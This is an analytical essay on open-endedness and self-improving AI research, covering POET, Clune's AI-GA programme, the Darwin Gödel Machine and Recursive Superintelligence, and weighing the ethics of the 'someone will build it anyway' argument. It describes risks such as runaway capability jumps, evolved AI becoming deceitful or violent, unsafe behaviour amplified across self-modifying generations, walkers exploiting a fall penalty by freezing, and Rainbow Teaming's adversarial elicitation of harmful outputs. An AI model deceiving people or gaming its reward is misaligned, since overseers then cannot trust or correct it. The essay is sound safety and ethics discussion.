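# "Someone will build it anyway": the inevitability argument for open-endedness research

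## What is open-endedness research, and why must it be defended?

Open-endedness research is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies open-ended search, which is meant to keep producing new and interesting things without a fixed final goal, as biological evolution does. It grew out of artificial life, whose researchers simulate evolution in software, and was long a small academic specialty. Some researchers in the field want to apply the idea to AI itself by building systems that invent and improve AI systems without end. Jeff Clune set out that programme in *AI-GAs* (2019), where he called it a more dangerous way of reaching powerful AI than the ordinary one but urged more people to work on it anyway. Advocates defend pursuing it despite the danger partly by arguing that someone will build the technology whatever they do.

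The defence is hard to judge without knowing roughly what these systems do. The easiest system to picture is a program that makes obstacle courses.

### POET

Most machine learning starts from a problem that a person has picked, such as recognising photographs or playing Go. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that makes up both the problems and the solutions. The solutions are simulated two-legged robots in a two-dimensional world. Each robot's controller is a small neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a few thousand adjustable numbers called weights. The problems are obstacle courses, each described by a few numbers that set the height of the stumps, the width of the gaps, the height and number of the steps, and the roughness of the ground. A robot earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting or straining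 its motors, and loses 100 for falling over. It solves a course if it reaches the far end with at least 230 points.

POET starts with one flat course and one walker with random weights. Then it repeats three operations.

1. It makes new courses. It copies a course whose walker already scores 200 or more and changes some of the numbers at random, so that a gap gets wider, say. The parent course's walker comes along as the first occupant. If that walker scores below 50 or above 300 on the new course, POET throws the course away as too hard or too easy. Courses unlike the existing ones get priority.
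2. It trains every walker on its own course, by a method called evolution strategies. The method tries 512 slightly altered copies of the walker and shifts the weights towards the alterations that scored well. Leaving out refinements, the new weights are θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ E(θ + σεᵢ)εᵢ, where θ stands for the old weights, εᵢ for the i-th random alteration, σ for its size, n for the number of copies, E for the score and α for the length of the step.
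3. Every so often it tries out the walkers from other courses on each course. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

POET doesn't train towards a chosen course. Wang and colleagues took three of the hard courses it had produced and tried to train new walkers on them directly, using the same training method and five attempts per course. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, while POET's own walkers scored above 230 on all three. The new walkers had learned to walk up to an obstacle and stop, which avoids the penalty for falling. One stood balanced with a foot in a wide gap until time ran out.

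The comparison somewhat favors POET, because the test courses came from POET's own runs and it had already solved them. But evolution strategies had handled the easier standard version of this task, and a control that raised the difficulty step by step towards the same courses also failed on many of them. Wang and colleagues found that swapping walkers between courses was essential. Skills learned on one course helped walkers that had got stuck on another, and the researchers could not have predicted which course would help which.

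Clune's case for doing without a goal rests on the same observation, that very ambitious goals give poor guidance on how to reach them. His example, taken from earlier work by Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, is an attempt to breed human intelligence from bacteria by selecting the ones that do best on IQ tests. Every bacterium would score zero, so the test would give no guidance. Worse, a measure can reward the wrong behavior, as the penalty for falling did with the frozen walkers. The microwave oven came out of radar research, and rewarding engineers for faster ovens would probably not have produced it.

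POET is far from endless, though. Its courses contain stumps, gaps, steps and rough ground, up to fixed maximum sizes, and Clune, who worked on it, notes that it can never produce a door, a lake or a game of chess. According to *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, the original still had difficulty balancing creativity against optimisation. So "open-ended" describes these researchers' goal, and the existing systems are early attempts at it.

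### The three pillars

Clune's 2019 paper applies this kind of search to a much larger problem. An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, itself learns how to produce general AI, by which he roughly means AI at least as smart as people. He contrasts it with what he calls the manual approach, in which researchers discover the parts of intelligence one at a time and someone eventually combines them. He lists dozens of candidate parts and doubts that combining them would be any easier than discovering them.

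Clune gives two reasons for thinking that an algorithm could do the job instead. The first is the history of the field. Researchers used to write the rules for computer vision by hand. Later they designed visual features by hand and let a program learn how to combine them, and from about 2012 they let the program learn everything, which worked better. The second is that evolution, a very simple algorithm, produced the human mind. Clune grants that evolution used an unfathomable amount of computation, and that nobody knows how far researchers can reduce that amount.

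An AI-GA needs three things, which he calls pillars. One is learned architectures. An architecture is the wiring plan of a neural network. People usually design it, but by 2019 automatic search had found designs that beat the human ones on standard image-recognition tests.

Another is learned learning algorithms. Training normally follows a fixed recipe that a person wrote. Researchers can instead use an outer training process to produce a system that learns well, much as evolution produced brains that learn within a lifetime. Neural networks tend to overwrite old skills when they learn new ones. Clune and his collaborators had used an outer training process to address this, producing a network that could learn 600 tasks one after another.

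The remaining pillar is generated environments, where the algorithm makes its own training problems and puts them in a useful order. POET is an early step towards this. Clune thought generated environments were the least studied pillar and probably the hardest, mainly because nobody knows how to reward an algorithm for making problems. He suggests rewarding it for problems on which earlier experience speeds up learning and on which there is still something to learn, though he expects that this won't simply work. In an experiment from the same period, he and his colleagues trained one network to make practice images for a second network that was learning to read handwritten digits. People would not recognise anything in the images, yet the second network learned to read real digits four times faster from them than from real examples.

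An AI-GA is different from an open-ended search, though the terms are easily confused. A program that composed new music forever would be open-ended but would never produce general AI. An AI-GA could have a fixed target, such as passing for human in conversation, and stop on reaching it. Clune prefers an AI-GA that is also open-ended, one that keeps generating problems and eventually produces general AI as the solution to some of them. He thought this path would more likely than not produce general AI before the manual path did, though he professed high uncertainty.

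### Self-improvement

In the 2019 scheme, a simple outer search can do all the improving, as evolution did, and the AI it produces need not do any. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs a better AI system, which designs a better one in turn, so the AI takes over the work of the search. By 2026 Clune had stopped separating the two ideas, and *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* treats "AI-generating algorithms" and "self-improving AI" as names for one thing. Others define recursive self-improvement more narrowly. According to NDTV's *When AI Builds AI*, Richard Socher, an AI researcher who now runs a company devoted to the idea, holds that asking one AI to improve another is merely improvement. He calls it recursive only when the whole sequence of having the idea, carrying it out and checking it runs automatically.

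*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), with Clune as a senior author, describes the system that best shows the link. The system starts with one coding agent, a language model with tools for reading, editing and running code. The agent reviews logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature for itself and writes it into its own code. The altered agent then takes a coding test. If it can still edit code, it joins an archive of variants. Any variant in the archive, even a mediocre one, has some chance of becoming the next parent. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on a subset of SWE-bench, a test of repairs to real software projects, up from 20.0% for the initial agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

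Zhang and colleagues also ran the experiment with the original agent making all the changes instead of the improved agents. Gains tapered off quickly. A version without the archive, which always built on the latest agent, also did worse because one bad change hampered everything after it. These results suggest that both the self-improvement and the open-ended search contributed to the gains.

The agents improved their scaffolding, which included their tools, their way of viewing files, and their practice of making several attempts and picking the best. The language model stayed frozen, and the agents could not change the procedure for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Researchers have since worked on that last limit. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a later system called Hyperagents makes the modification procedure itself editable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic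 Systems* (2026), a survey, describes another descendant, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by the performance of whole family lines of agents. Retraining the model itself, which Zhang and colleagues left for future work because of the cost, would be a far bigger step.

### The dangers Clune listed

Researchers do not normally have to explain why they work in their field, but in 2019 Clune himself asked why he should write a paper to recruit people to research that he considered more dangerous than the alternative. He gave three reasons for thinking it more dangerous.

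One worry is a sudden jump in ability. An AI-GA is by definition an attempt to start a runaway process that ends in something smarter than people. Clune could imagine a set of ingredients producing little of interest for years, until somebody adds a missing one and the same amount of computation sets off an explosion in ability. He found it far more conceivable here than on the manual path that a scientist could start an experiment, go to bed and wake to find a new intelligence. He thought this was unlikely to happen soon and expected to see plenty of progress first, but he would not rule out a large step without warning. The Darwin Gödel Machine has shown no such jump. Its scores climbed over two weeks of computing and ended below those of the best commercial systems of the time. This is weak reassurance, because Clune was worried about what happens when the last ingredient is added.

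The values of the resulting AI are another worry. Someone who builds a machine piece by piece has more say over what it pursues than someone who sets up a competition and waits for a winner. If the competition resembles nature's, the winner may be violent or deceitful because those traits helped it win. Clune adds that if ruthless competition is the faster way to general AI, or if people think so, some organisation may choose it despite the risk. Zhang and colleagues, who ran their agents in sealed-off software environments, describe a milder form of the values problem. If a test leaves out safety, a loop that optimises for the test could amplify bad behaviour from one generation to the next.

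Finally, an AI-GA is likely to produce a very large black box, because people understand systems they have grown less well than systems they have built. This is the weakest of the three reasons for singling out AI-GAs. Clune partly concedes this, noting that ordinary neural networks are already so opaque that some extra opacity may not matter. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a partial counterexample, since its changes are lines of Python that a person can read and trace from parent to child. Zhang and colleagues still expect that repeated self-modification could make the logic increasingly hard to follow.

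Clune also raises a concern about the AI systems themselves. Evolution produced human intelligence through an enormous amount of animal suffering. If simulated creatures can feel anything, an algorithm that copies evolution might make them suffer too, and he asks whether society should ban research into such algorithms. He wrote that raising this concern was a risk to his career.

Clune argued that society should shift a substantial amount of research investment to AI-generating algorithms (AI-GAs), even if they had only a 1% to 5% chance of reaching general AI first. His proposal was conditional on the benefits of getting there sooner outweighing the risks of getting there this way. He believed that they do, but a reader who doubts this has no reason to accept the proposal.

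### From a few scientists to a company

In 2019 it was easy to ask researchers to take up this work. Clune counted tens of thousands of researchers on the manual path and "very few scientists" on his own, and he presented the small numbers as an attraction because there was less to read and less risk that somebody else would publish first.

Recursive Superintelligence came out of stealth in May 2026 with about $650 million from investors, at a valuation of $4.65 billion. It had fewer than 30 staff and was only months old, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise*. Socher is the chief executive, and GV, Google's venture capital arm and a lead investor, names seven other co-founders: Tim Rocktäschel, Alexey Dosovitskiy, Josh Tobin, Caiming Xiong, Yuandong Tian, Tim Shi and Jeff Clune. The Next Web (2026) observed that week that no major AI laboratory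 had organised an entire company around recursive self-improvement. In July 2026, the company signed a $410 million agreement to run its automated research on Amazon's computers for several years (Amazon, 2026).

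## What do the advocates say?

In 2019, Clune asked why he should publicise a path he thought more dangerous. He was working at Uber's AI laboratory and the University of Wyoming, and he was justifying a paper. In 2026 he answered nearly the same question as co-founder of a company that is trying to build the technology. Both answers include the inevitability claim, that people will build a technology whatever any one person or group decides, but he draws different conclusions from it. Other researchers in the field wrote about its dangers in the years between, and most of them defended their work in other ways.

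### 2019: why publish?

Clune leaves the question of whether anybody should create general AI to articles devoted to it, and deals with the problems specific to AI-generating algorithms. He then gives his reasons for publicising these algorithms despite the dangers.

He believes that technological advances, on balance, do more good than harm, but he adds that general AI is very different from earlier technologies and could be an exception. His reason therefore carries little weight, because the record of vaccines and railways is a poor guide to a technology that may be unlike any before it.

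He also thinks society is better off knowing about the path, including its risks, because people can then prepare. Later in the same section he imagines a 1% chance that a civilisation-ending asteroid will arrive within decades, and says it would be foolish not to start discussing how to track it. This is a good argument for discussing a danger, but a weaker one for publicising a research programme, because publicity could speed up the research, while discussing an asteroid doesn't bring it closer.

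Clune makes the inevitability claim last. He finds it hard to imagine that society will not take this path if it is the fastest one to general AI, and he struggles to think of powerful technologies that humanity didn't invent soon after it became able to. He gives no examples or citations, so the historical premise rests on his own impression. He concludes that "if it is inevitable", people should know the risks and start organising to reduce them.

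He qualifies this with two conditions, and his conclusion is modest. Someone who hoped nobody would ever build an AI-generating algorithm could accept it, because preparing for one doesn't require helping to build it.

Clune reports that very intelligent people disagreed with his decision to make the path public, and that the decision was not easy, though he had discussed it with them at length. He doesn't name them or give their arguments, but presumably they feared that publicity would bring more people to the path sooner. He concluded that publishing was a service to society and better than keeping the knowledge secret among a few experts.

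None of this explains why more people should *work* on the path. Clune argues for that elsewhere in the paper. Society spends billions of dollars on the manual path and billions more on trying to copy animal brains in software, but little on his path. He thinks his is worth following even if it turns out to be slow, because it could show how a simple process produces intelligence, how often that is likely to happen elsewhere in the universe, and what other kinds of mind are possible. He looks forward to studying the alien cultures that different runs might create. The methods should also be useful along the way, since automatic design helps with tasks far smaller than general AI.

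Most of these reasons don't depend on Clune's inevitability claim. They are also in slight tension with it, because if society is bound to take this path, he shouldn't need to recruit people to it. His answer seems to be that recruits would speed things up. He wants society to put resources into the field to "catalyze its progress".

### 2020 to 2025: other defences

A year later Clune returned to the dangers with two colleagues from Uber in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020). They wanted artificial life researchers to study the safety of open-ended search. They expected the method to become more popular and thought that progress might accelerate as it attracted more interest and computing power. This is a cautious forecast about an academic field, but it is enough to support their case, since safety research would be worth doing even if the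 field only might grow.

They also explain why such systems are hard to control. In ordinary machine learning, researchers write down a measure of what they want and train towards it. In open-ended search, the measure is only a guess about what will keep producing interesting results. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, and human intelligence was one of many by-products. The agents that the search produces also have drives of their own, which can cause harm when conditions change. Hunger once kept people alive, but in rich countries obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does. A designer can therefore reward the wrong thing, and the resulting agents can also want something other than what was rewarded. Ecoffet and colleagues don't regard this second problem as wholly bad, because much of what people value, such as justice and creativity, came from their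 ability to want things other than reproduction.

To illustrate the choice between creativity and control, the three researchers imagine two societies trying to invent something. One shares every scientific finding freely and makes progress, but it also spreads discoveries such as better biological weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell each other, which greatly slows them down. The researchers say it is unclear how to get the most benefit for the least risk. They mean the two societies as a metaphor for search algorithms, but the metaphor also fits Clune's own decision in 2019 rather well, including a drawback of openness that he left out when he explained the decision.

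By 2021 Clune was dividing his time between the University of British Columbia and OpenAI, which had also hired most of his old Uber team. *Getting AI to create itself* (Heaven, 2021), in MIT Technology Review, quotes him at length on why the idea is promising. His main point is again the precedent of evolution, and he doesn't argue in the article that someone else will build the technology if he does not. He mostly wants more discussion of the dangers, and complains that people in machine learning rarely talk about their overall path to extremely powerful AI. The article's reservations come mainly from Jane Wang, a DeepMind researcher, who points out that open-ended systems are unexpected by definition and therefore harder to control.

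The most ambitious defence of the field in this period came from a group at Google DeepMind that included Tim Rocktäschel, who later co-founded Recursive. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue that any AI able to outdo every human across a wide range of tasks must be open-ended. They start with a formal definition, in which an observer watches a system produce a series of things, such as aircraft designs, and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items, and let E be the average over random outcomes. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

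- *Novelty.* For every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict is on its way.
- *Learnability.* Whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the series makes any given item easier to predict.

A television showing random static is learnable, but it stops being novel once the observer has worked out the pattern of the noise. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new kinds of noise, it stays novel, but the observer learns nothing about what the next kind will be. POET, the program that invents obstacle courses, is open-ended until its walkers can solve every course it can make. Language models trained on a fixed collection of text are not open-ended, because an observer could eventually learn the whole collection.

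Hughes and colleagues reason that people and societies accumulate knowledge by open-ended invention, so a superhuman AI would have to be capable of it too. They add that the fastest path to such an AI will be to combine language models with open-ended algorithms and have the system learn as science does, by making and testing hypotheses. If they are right, the inevitability claim is stronger, because a developer who wants superhuman AI has to make it open-ended at some point. Clune's 2019 comparison, in contrast, gave a cautious society a safer alternative, since people might reach general AI by building it by hand. The argument of Hughes and colleagues doesn't show whether anyone will build superhuman AI.

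Hughes and colleagues list several unsolved problems with open-ended systems. People may fail to understand what such a system produces or be unable to steer it, and society may not adapt in time. A powerful system with these problems, they write, is "not one we should be striving to build". They call the solutions minimum specifications, a condition on building that would hold even if a less careful group were about to build the system anyway. Their safety discussion does use the word "inevitable", but about unforeseen failures, and they conclude that systems should be able to adapt when failures happen.

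Part of this safety case follows from the definition of open-endedness. A system that people can no longer understand is no longer learnable for them, so it no longer counts as open-ended from their point of view. This gives researchers who want open-endedness a reason to care about human understanding, but a runaway system that no longer met the definition would keep working and be just as powerful.

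Clune took up the inevitability claim again in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), written with Shengran Hu and Cong Lu. The paper describes a forerunner of the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which one language model (GPT-4 in most tests) writes and tests a series of programs that organise the work of a cheaper model, GPT-3.5. After 30 rounds, the best design found for mathematics problems scored 53.4%, against 39.0% for the best human-made design. On science questions the scores were 34.6% and 31.6%, a difference within the margin of error.

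In the revised paper, the three researchers say that the broad debate about whether to advance AI capabilities is outside its scope, and they defend publication on narrower grounds. They think the community should know that, as their result shows, anyone with paid access to a language model can program this kind of search without expensive hardware. They add that the continued development of self-improving systems "appears inevitable", and they hope that sharing the work will inspire safer versions. Clune also argued in 2019 that inevitability was a reason for publicity and safety research.

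The evidence that someone will build open-ended systems anyway is better than it was in 2019. If a small group can build one with rented access to somebody else's model, one group's restraint will not prevent much. That makes the claim plausible for programs that rearrange calls to an existing language model, but it may not hold for systems that retrain the model itself, which cost far more to run.

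*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) describes models that get better at writing programs to solve abstract puzzles. It addresses the danger of self-improvement by noting that the models' gains slowed down instead of growing without limit, but concedes that the general principle could inspire more capable systems. It justifies releasing all its code on grounds of transparency, much as Clune had argued that society is better off knowing.

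*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) offers the sharpest contrast, proposing that AI systems and human researchers improve together. It calls self-improvement "fraught with danger" and argues for building AI that is good at doing research alongside people, from the first idea to the experiment, as a safer goal that is also easier to reach. It also says there is still time before AI eclipses humans in all endeavours, including AI research. The paper agrees with Clune that the technology is dangerous and seems to agree that something like it is coming, but it concludes that researchers should aim for a different system.

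### 2026: why build?

Recursive argues for itself publicly on grounds of speed and benefit. On its home page, it starts from the two observations that Clune relied on in 2019, the precedent of evolution and the replacement of hand-designed methods by learned ones. It says the logical conclusion is that "the fastest path to superintelligence" will be AI that recursively improves itself using open-ended algorithms. The company plans to automate AI research first and then every other science. It describes the possible benefits as astronomical and says that it will prioritise safety and that it is time to "massively scale up" this kind of AI.

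The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* quotes the same sentence about the fastest path from the launch announcement. In Amazon's announcement of the computing deal, Socher speaks of the "clearest path" and justifies it by saying that AI is code and AI can write code. The company's statement of its aims doesn't include the inevitability claim.

The company's sentence has none of the uncertainty that Clune expressed in 2019. Socher told TechCrunch that the company was using open-endedness to reach recursive self-improvement, "which no one has yet achieved" (Brandom, 2026, *What happens when AI starts building itself?*). So the claim to be on the fastest path is a forecast about an unproven method, from people who are raising money to pursue it. They may well be right, but the announcement isn't independent evidence that they are.

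Clune's own defence, *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, is more personal. He writes that he has thought about the question for over a decade and lost sleep over it. He points to his record of calling for AI safety, which includes a joint article in *Science* and advice to officials in the United States, Europe and Canada. To readers who worry about self-improving AI, he writes, "I am one of you." He then gives three reasons.

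His case for the benefits begins with children dying of leukaemia and parents with Alzheimer's disease. He thinks superintelligent AI could cure all diseases and create abundance without further damage to the planet. He expects massive disruption on the way and wants society to rethink how it shares resources, but he judges that the technology is likely to be "massively net beneficial". He doesn't repeat the 2019 warning that this technology might be an exception to technology's good record. He still acknowledges tremendous risks, but he now expects the benefits to be larger.

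"I believe it's inevitable that humanity will make self-improving AI," he writes, and concludes that the best thing he can do is work hard to make it as safe and beneficial as possible. He wants the best minds working on the technology, especially people who care about safety. He respects those who would rather not work on it, but says he feels compelled to.

Clune argues that open-ended methods can make AI development safer. His examples include Rainbow Teaming, which Rocktäschel worked on. As Socher explains it to Brandom, developers use one AI to find many different ways of making another AI say harmful things, then use the results to harden the second AI. Socher says all the major laboratories now use the idea. Clune also lists two of his own methods, one for discovering what a model can do and one for inventing new strategies by having models play against each other. These methods find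 surprising abilities and failures in today's most capable models, and he expects they can help patch them.

The safety tools are good evidence that research on open-endedness can be useful, but they don't show that anyone needs to build self-improving AI. Rainbow Teaming tests models that already exist, and a laboratory could use it without letting an AI redesign itself.

The inevitability claim has changed more than the other reasons. Clune used to put an "if" in front of it, and now he states it as his belief. He offers no evidence for it in the essay, though he gave some in his 2019 remark about past technologies. In 2019 he used the claim as a reason to warn people and get organised. Now he uses it as a reason for careful people to build the technology, an inference that the rest of this account calls the better-us argument. He had worked on these algorithms long before 2019, so the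 change in his argument doesn't mark the start of his work on them.

On its own, his sentence about making the technology safe could also describe someone who tests AI systems or writes regulations and never builds one. It becomes an argument for building only when he adds that he wants careful people working on the technology itself. He wrote the essay because he had co-founded Recursive, and he presents the company as a place that will take the responsibility seriously. He doesn't separately explain why making self-improving AI safer requires another company trying to build it first.

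In his conclusion, he combines the inevitability argument with his belief that the benefits are more likely than not to outweigh the risks. He speaks for himself throughout and doesn't tell readers that they have a duty to join him.

### Who doesn't argue this way

Clune's co-founders give different reasons. In an interview with Thought Economics, Socher argues from what he calls constructive optimism, the view that technology is the best solution to most problems and that people who can work on a solution should do so. He sees self-improving AI as the next, and perhaps last, step in a long effort to remove manual engineering from AI.

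He also disputes the danger, finding it unclear why greater intelligence should lead to a wish to kill everyone. He argues that AI can also help defend against deliberate misuse. He assumes that any system has a finite number of weak points and that AI will make it almost free to attack each of them, so a defender with the same AI can run every attack first and protect the system in advance. He expects people who want to prevent a catastrophe to have far more resources than those who want to cause one.

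The argument works best for software. With a biological virus, finding the weak point may become easy while making and distributing a vaccine stays slow, and attackers don't have to wait for the defenders to finish. But he doesn't need the inevitability claim, because someone who thinks the technology is good and the danger manageable can recommend building it without mentioning what others will do.

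The Decoder reports that Rocktäschel's stated reason comes from the science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem, who described an "information barrier", the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to keep up. Recursive hopes to break through that barrier, so Rocktäschel is arguing that the world needs such AI. Joel Lehman forecasts in the 2020 paper that the field might grow. Clune credits Lehman and Kenneth Stanley with shaping his thinking about open-ended search, but doesn't attribute the inevitability claim to either of them.

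Clune is therefore the argument's main advocate, and Hu and Lu share a milder version of it. It isn't the field's shared view or Recursive's official position. It appeals most to people who think the work is dangerous and want to do it anyway, and few others say both as openly as Clune does.

### The argument as numbered premises

Clune never sets out the whole argument in one place, so the version below combines his two texts with the company's claim about speed, a point he left conditional in 2019. It is meant to be as strong as the advocates' statements allow.

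1. Self-improving AI could bring enormous benefits, and these are likely to outweigh the harms. (Clune, 2026)
2. It also carries serious risks, some of which hand-built AI doesn't share, so it matters a great deal how people build it. (Clune, 2019 and 2026)
3. AI that improves itself by open-ended algorithms is the fastest path to superintelligence. (Recursive, 2026; Clune thought something similar more likely than not in 2019)
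4. Humanity builds powerful technologies soon after it becomes able to, and it will not pass over the fastest path. (Clune, 2019)
5. So humanity will make self-improving AI, whatever any one person or group decides. (Clune, 2026)
6. If people who care about safety work on the technology, it will go better than it would without them, partly because open-ended methods can find and repair failures in AI systems. (Clune, 2026)
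7. So people who care about safety should build it themselves. (the better-us argument)

Premise 5 changes the question that a careful researcher has to answer. If the technology is avoidable, the question is whether the world would be better with it or without it, and the argument depends mostly on premise 1. If it is coming anyway, the question is what difference the researcher would make by taking part. Even someone who rejected premise 1 and expected the technology to do more harm than good could then accept the conclusion, provided that their taking part would reduce the harm.

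That makes premise 6 the one that needs the most scrutiny. Clune supports it by citing his intentions and the safety tools, but those tools can be developed without building self-improving AI. The premise also has to hold for a company that has investors and claims to be on the fastest path, and such a company may affect the rest of the field in ways that one conscientious scientist would not.

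## If someone will build it anyway, should careful researchers build it too?

Even if Clune is right that humanity will build self-improving AI whatever any one person or group decides, it doesn't follow that careful researchers should help build it. Plenty of bad things will happen whatever you do, and that isn't normally a reason to take part in them. Whether you should join depends on your counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens if you act and what happens if you don't.

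People who give career advice often use this idea. One example on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can, is a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. The difference she makes is smaller than 100 lives, because somebody else would probably have taken the job if she hadn't. The better-us argument applies the same reasoning to harm. If a careless developer would have done the damage anyway, a careful one who gets there first does less harm than it seems, and may even do good.

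### The chemist's excuse

The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed this reasoning in a 1975 paper, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". He starts with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that if he doesn't do it, someone else will.

Glover points out that the same argument would excuse working as a hired killer, running a gas chamber at Belsen or being chief torturer for the South African police, since somebody will always be willing to do those jobs. Most people wouldn't take the excuse seriously in those cases, but he thinks it is very hard to refute, especially for people who judge actions mainly by their consequences.

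Bernard Williams's example of George is closer to Clune's case, because George's replacement would be worse than George. The University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* describes George as having a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist can get him decently paid work in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that he isn't keen on it either, but that the laboratory will continue even if George refuses, and that the person who would get the job instead would pursue the research with far greater zeal.

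If only outcomes matter, George should take the job. The philosopher William MacAskill (2014) gives the most careful defence of this kind of reasoning in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. He imagines Sophie, an altruistic graduate who could work as an engineer for a petrochemical company and give much of her salary to charity. If she turns the job down, someone else will take it. She has no reason to expect to cause more carbon emissions than that person, and she might cause less because she cares about climate change. Nobody is worse off if she accepts, and the people her donations help are better off. MacAskill says that all of the worst-off people in the world would want her to take the job if they understood the situation.

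This is a good argument, and it applies fairly easily to AI. The people who would suffer in an AI disaster would presumably want someone careful running the experiment, and a researcher who stays away to avoid complicity leaves them with someone worse. Glover makes a similar complaint about what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that the lie may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through me. Other people will probably suffer so that the person who refuses can avoid complicity. Glover adds that we can admire someone who refuses and still think the refusal was the wrong decision.

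MacAskill doesn't extend this defense to hit men, concentration camp guards or child traffickers, partly because the moral reasons against such work are much stronger. For other jobs, it matters whether the harm is intended. A trader whose speculation hurts poor people doesn't intend to hurt them. If she does less damage than her replacement would, he compares her to someone who diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. If she does more damage, she is like a bomber pilot who destroys an arms factory knowing that civilians will die. Then the benefit has to be much greater than the harm, because causing a harm counts for more than providing a benefit of the same size. Advocates of open-endedness don't intend a disaster either, so the comparison that fits them depends on whether joining the research makes a disaster more likely.

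The first problem with using these examples to defend Recursive is that the good person in them usually does less of the harmful thing. Sophie might emit less carbon, and George would work with less zeal. MacAskill's real-life case is Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran munitions factories badly for the Nazis and used the money to save about 1,200 Jews. Recursive, by contrast, advertises its speed, so Clune's claim has to be that the company will build the technology more safely. That could be true, but the examples of George and Schindler don't support it.

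The other is that George and Sophie are filling a vacancy that someone else would fill if they didn't. Clune and his colleagues started a new company. Some of its people and money would have gone into AI anyway, since the founders could have worked at other laboratories and the investors might have funded those laboratories. But there is now one more competitor than there would have been, which isn't true when George takes a job.

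Taking even an ordinary job does more than replace one person with another. The person you beat to it takes another job, which displaces somebody else, and so on down a chain. Benjamin Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the "Iteration Effect". So the careless researcher you kept out of one laboratory may now be working for a rival.

80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) partly retreats from an idea that the careers organisation had helped to popularise. It says that anyone who wants to be confident that replaceability makes their impact low needs a much more detailed analysis, and that people who fit a job well are probably not especially replaceable. This weakens the inevitability argument when a leading researcher makes it. The better Clune is at inventing self-improving systems, the less likely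 it is that somebody else would have invented the same things at the same time. But his care would also be hard to replace, which counts in favour of his doing the work.

### What the excuse leaves out

Glover doesn't think "what if everyone did that?" is a good objection to his scientist's argument. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he says the action must be described fully. The question then becomes what would happen if every qualified biologist took such a job *when an equally qualified person would otherwise have taken it*, and the answer is that nothing much would change. Leaving out what others will do leads to bad advice. For example, a country might disarm alone because it would be good if everyone disarmed, and then be destroyed.

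Glover's own objection is that "someone else will" leaves out some of the consequences. If the scientist turns the job down, he could do something useful instead, which the person who takes his place might not have done. If he accepts, colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research. If he refuses on principle, he slightly improves the moral climate of science, and he can campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. He also has to live with his choice. A scientist who takes the job planning to work slowly has to lie every day, and Glover doubts that people can keep that sort of dishonesty out of the rest of their lives.

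Glover admits that these effects may be tiny for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects. They would be large for someone like Bertrand Russell. Within AI, Clune is closer to Russell. His curriculum vitae lists a 2026 New York Times article headlined "Notable Researchers Join $4 Billion Effort to Build Self-Improving A.I." The headline emphasizes the researchers' prominence, which lends the project some credibility. Clune may well be sincere when he tells worried readers that he is worried too, but he also makes it easier for other worried people to join.

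Some of these effects are too small for anyone to notice. In an example from Glover, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. A week later they return with moral qualms. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, so this time every bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but together they have again taken everyone's lunch. Glover concludes that if a hundred acts together cause a noticeable harm, each act is responsible for a hundredth of it. A new laboratory that makes the competition only imperceptibly more dangerous is in the same position as one bandit, particularly if several other laboratories start up with the same excuse.

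Still, he ends up closer to Clune than his examples suggest. He thinks we should accept the excuse when the side effects aren't enough to defeat it, though perhaps not always in print, because less subtle and more self-interested people might misuse it. He puts this at the very end of the article and says he is hiding it there. Clune, by contrast, has published his version on his website.

Williams makes a different objection in *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), his book with J. J. C. Smart. He says George should turn the job down even though accepting it would lead to a better outcome. He thinks it is absurd to demand that someone drop a project or conviction that their life is about because other people's plans have changed which choice has the best outcome. That would turn the person into a channel between everybody else's projects and the best available outcome, and Williams calls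 it an attack on the person's integrity in the most literal sense.

I don't think much of this applies to Clune, who has spent over a decade on this technology and wants it to exist.

This objection gives a reason to refuse to people like George, here safety researchers who think building such systems is wrong and who hear the better-us argument from a recruiter. Even for them, it depends on what they care about. MacAskill gives the example of Friedrich Engels, who hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to pay for Karl Marx's research. Similarly, a researcher whose deepest commitment is to preventing a disaster might join a laboratory, but one whose commitment is to not causing a disaster would have to refuse.

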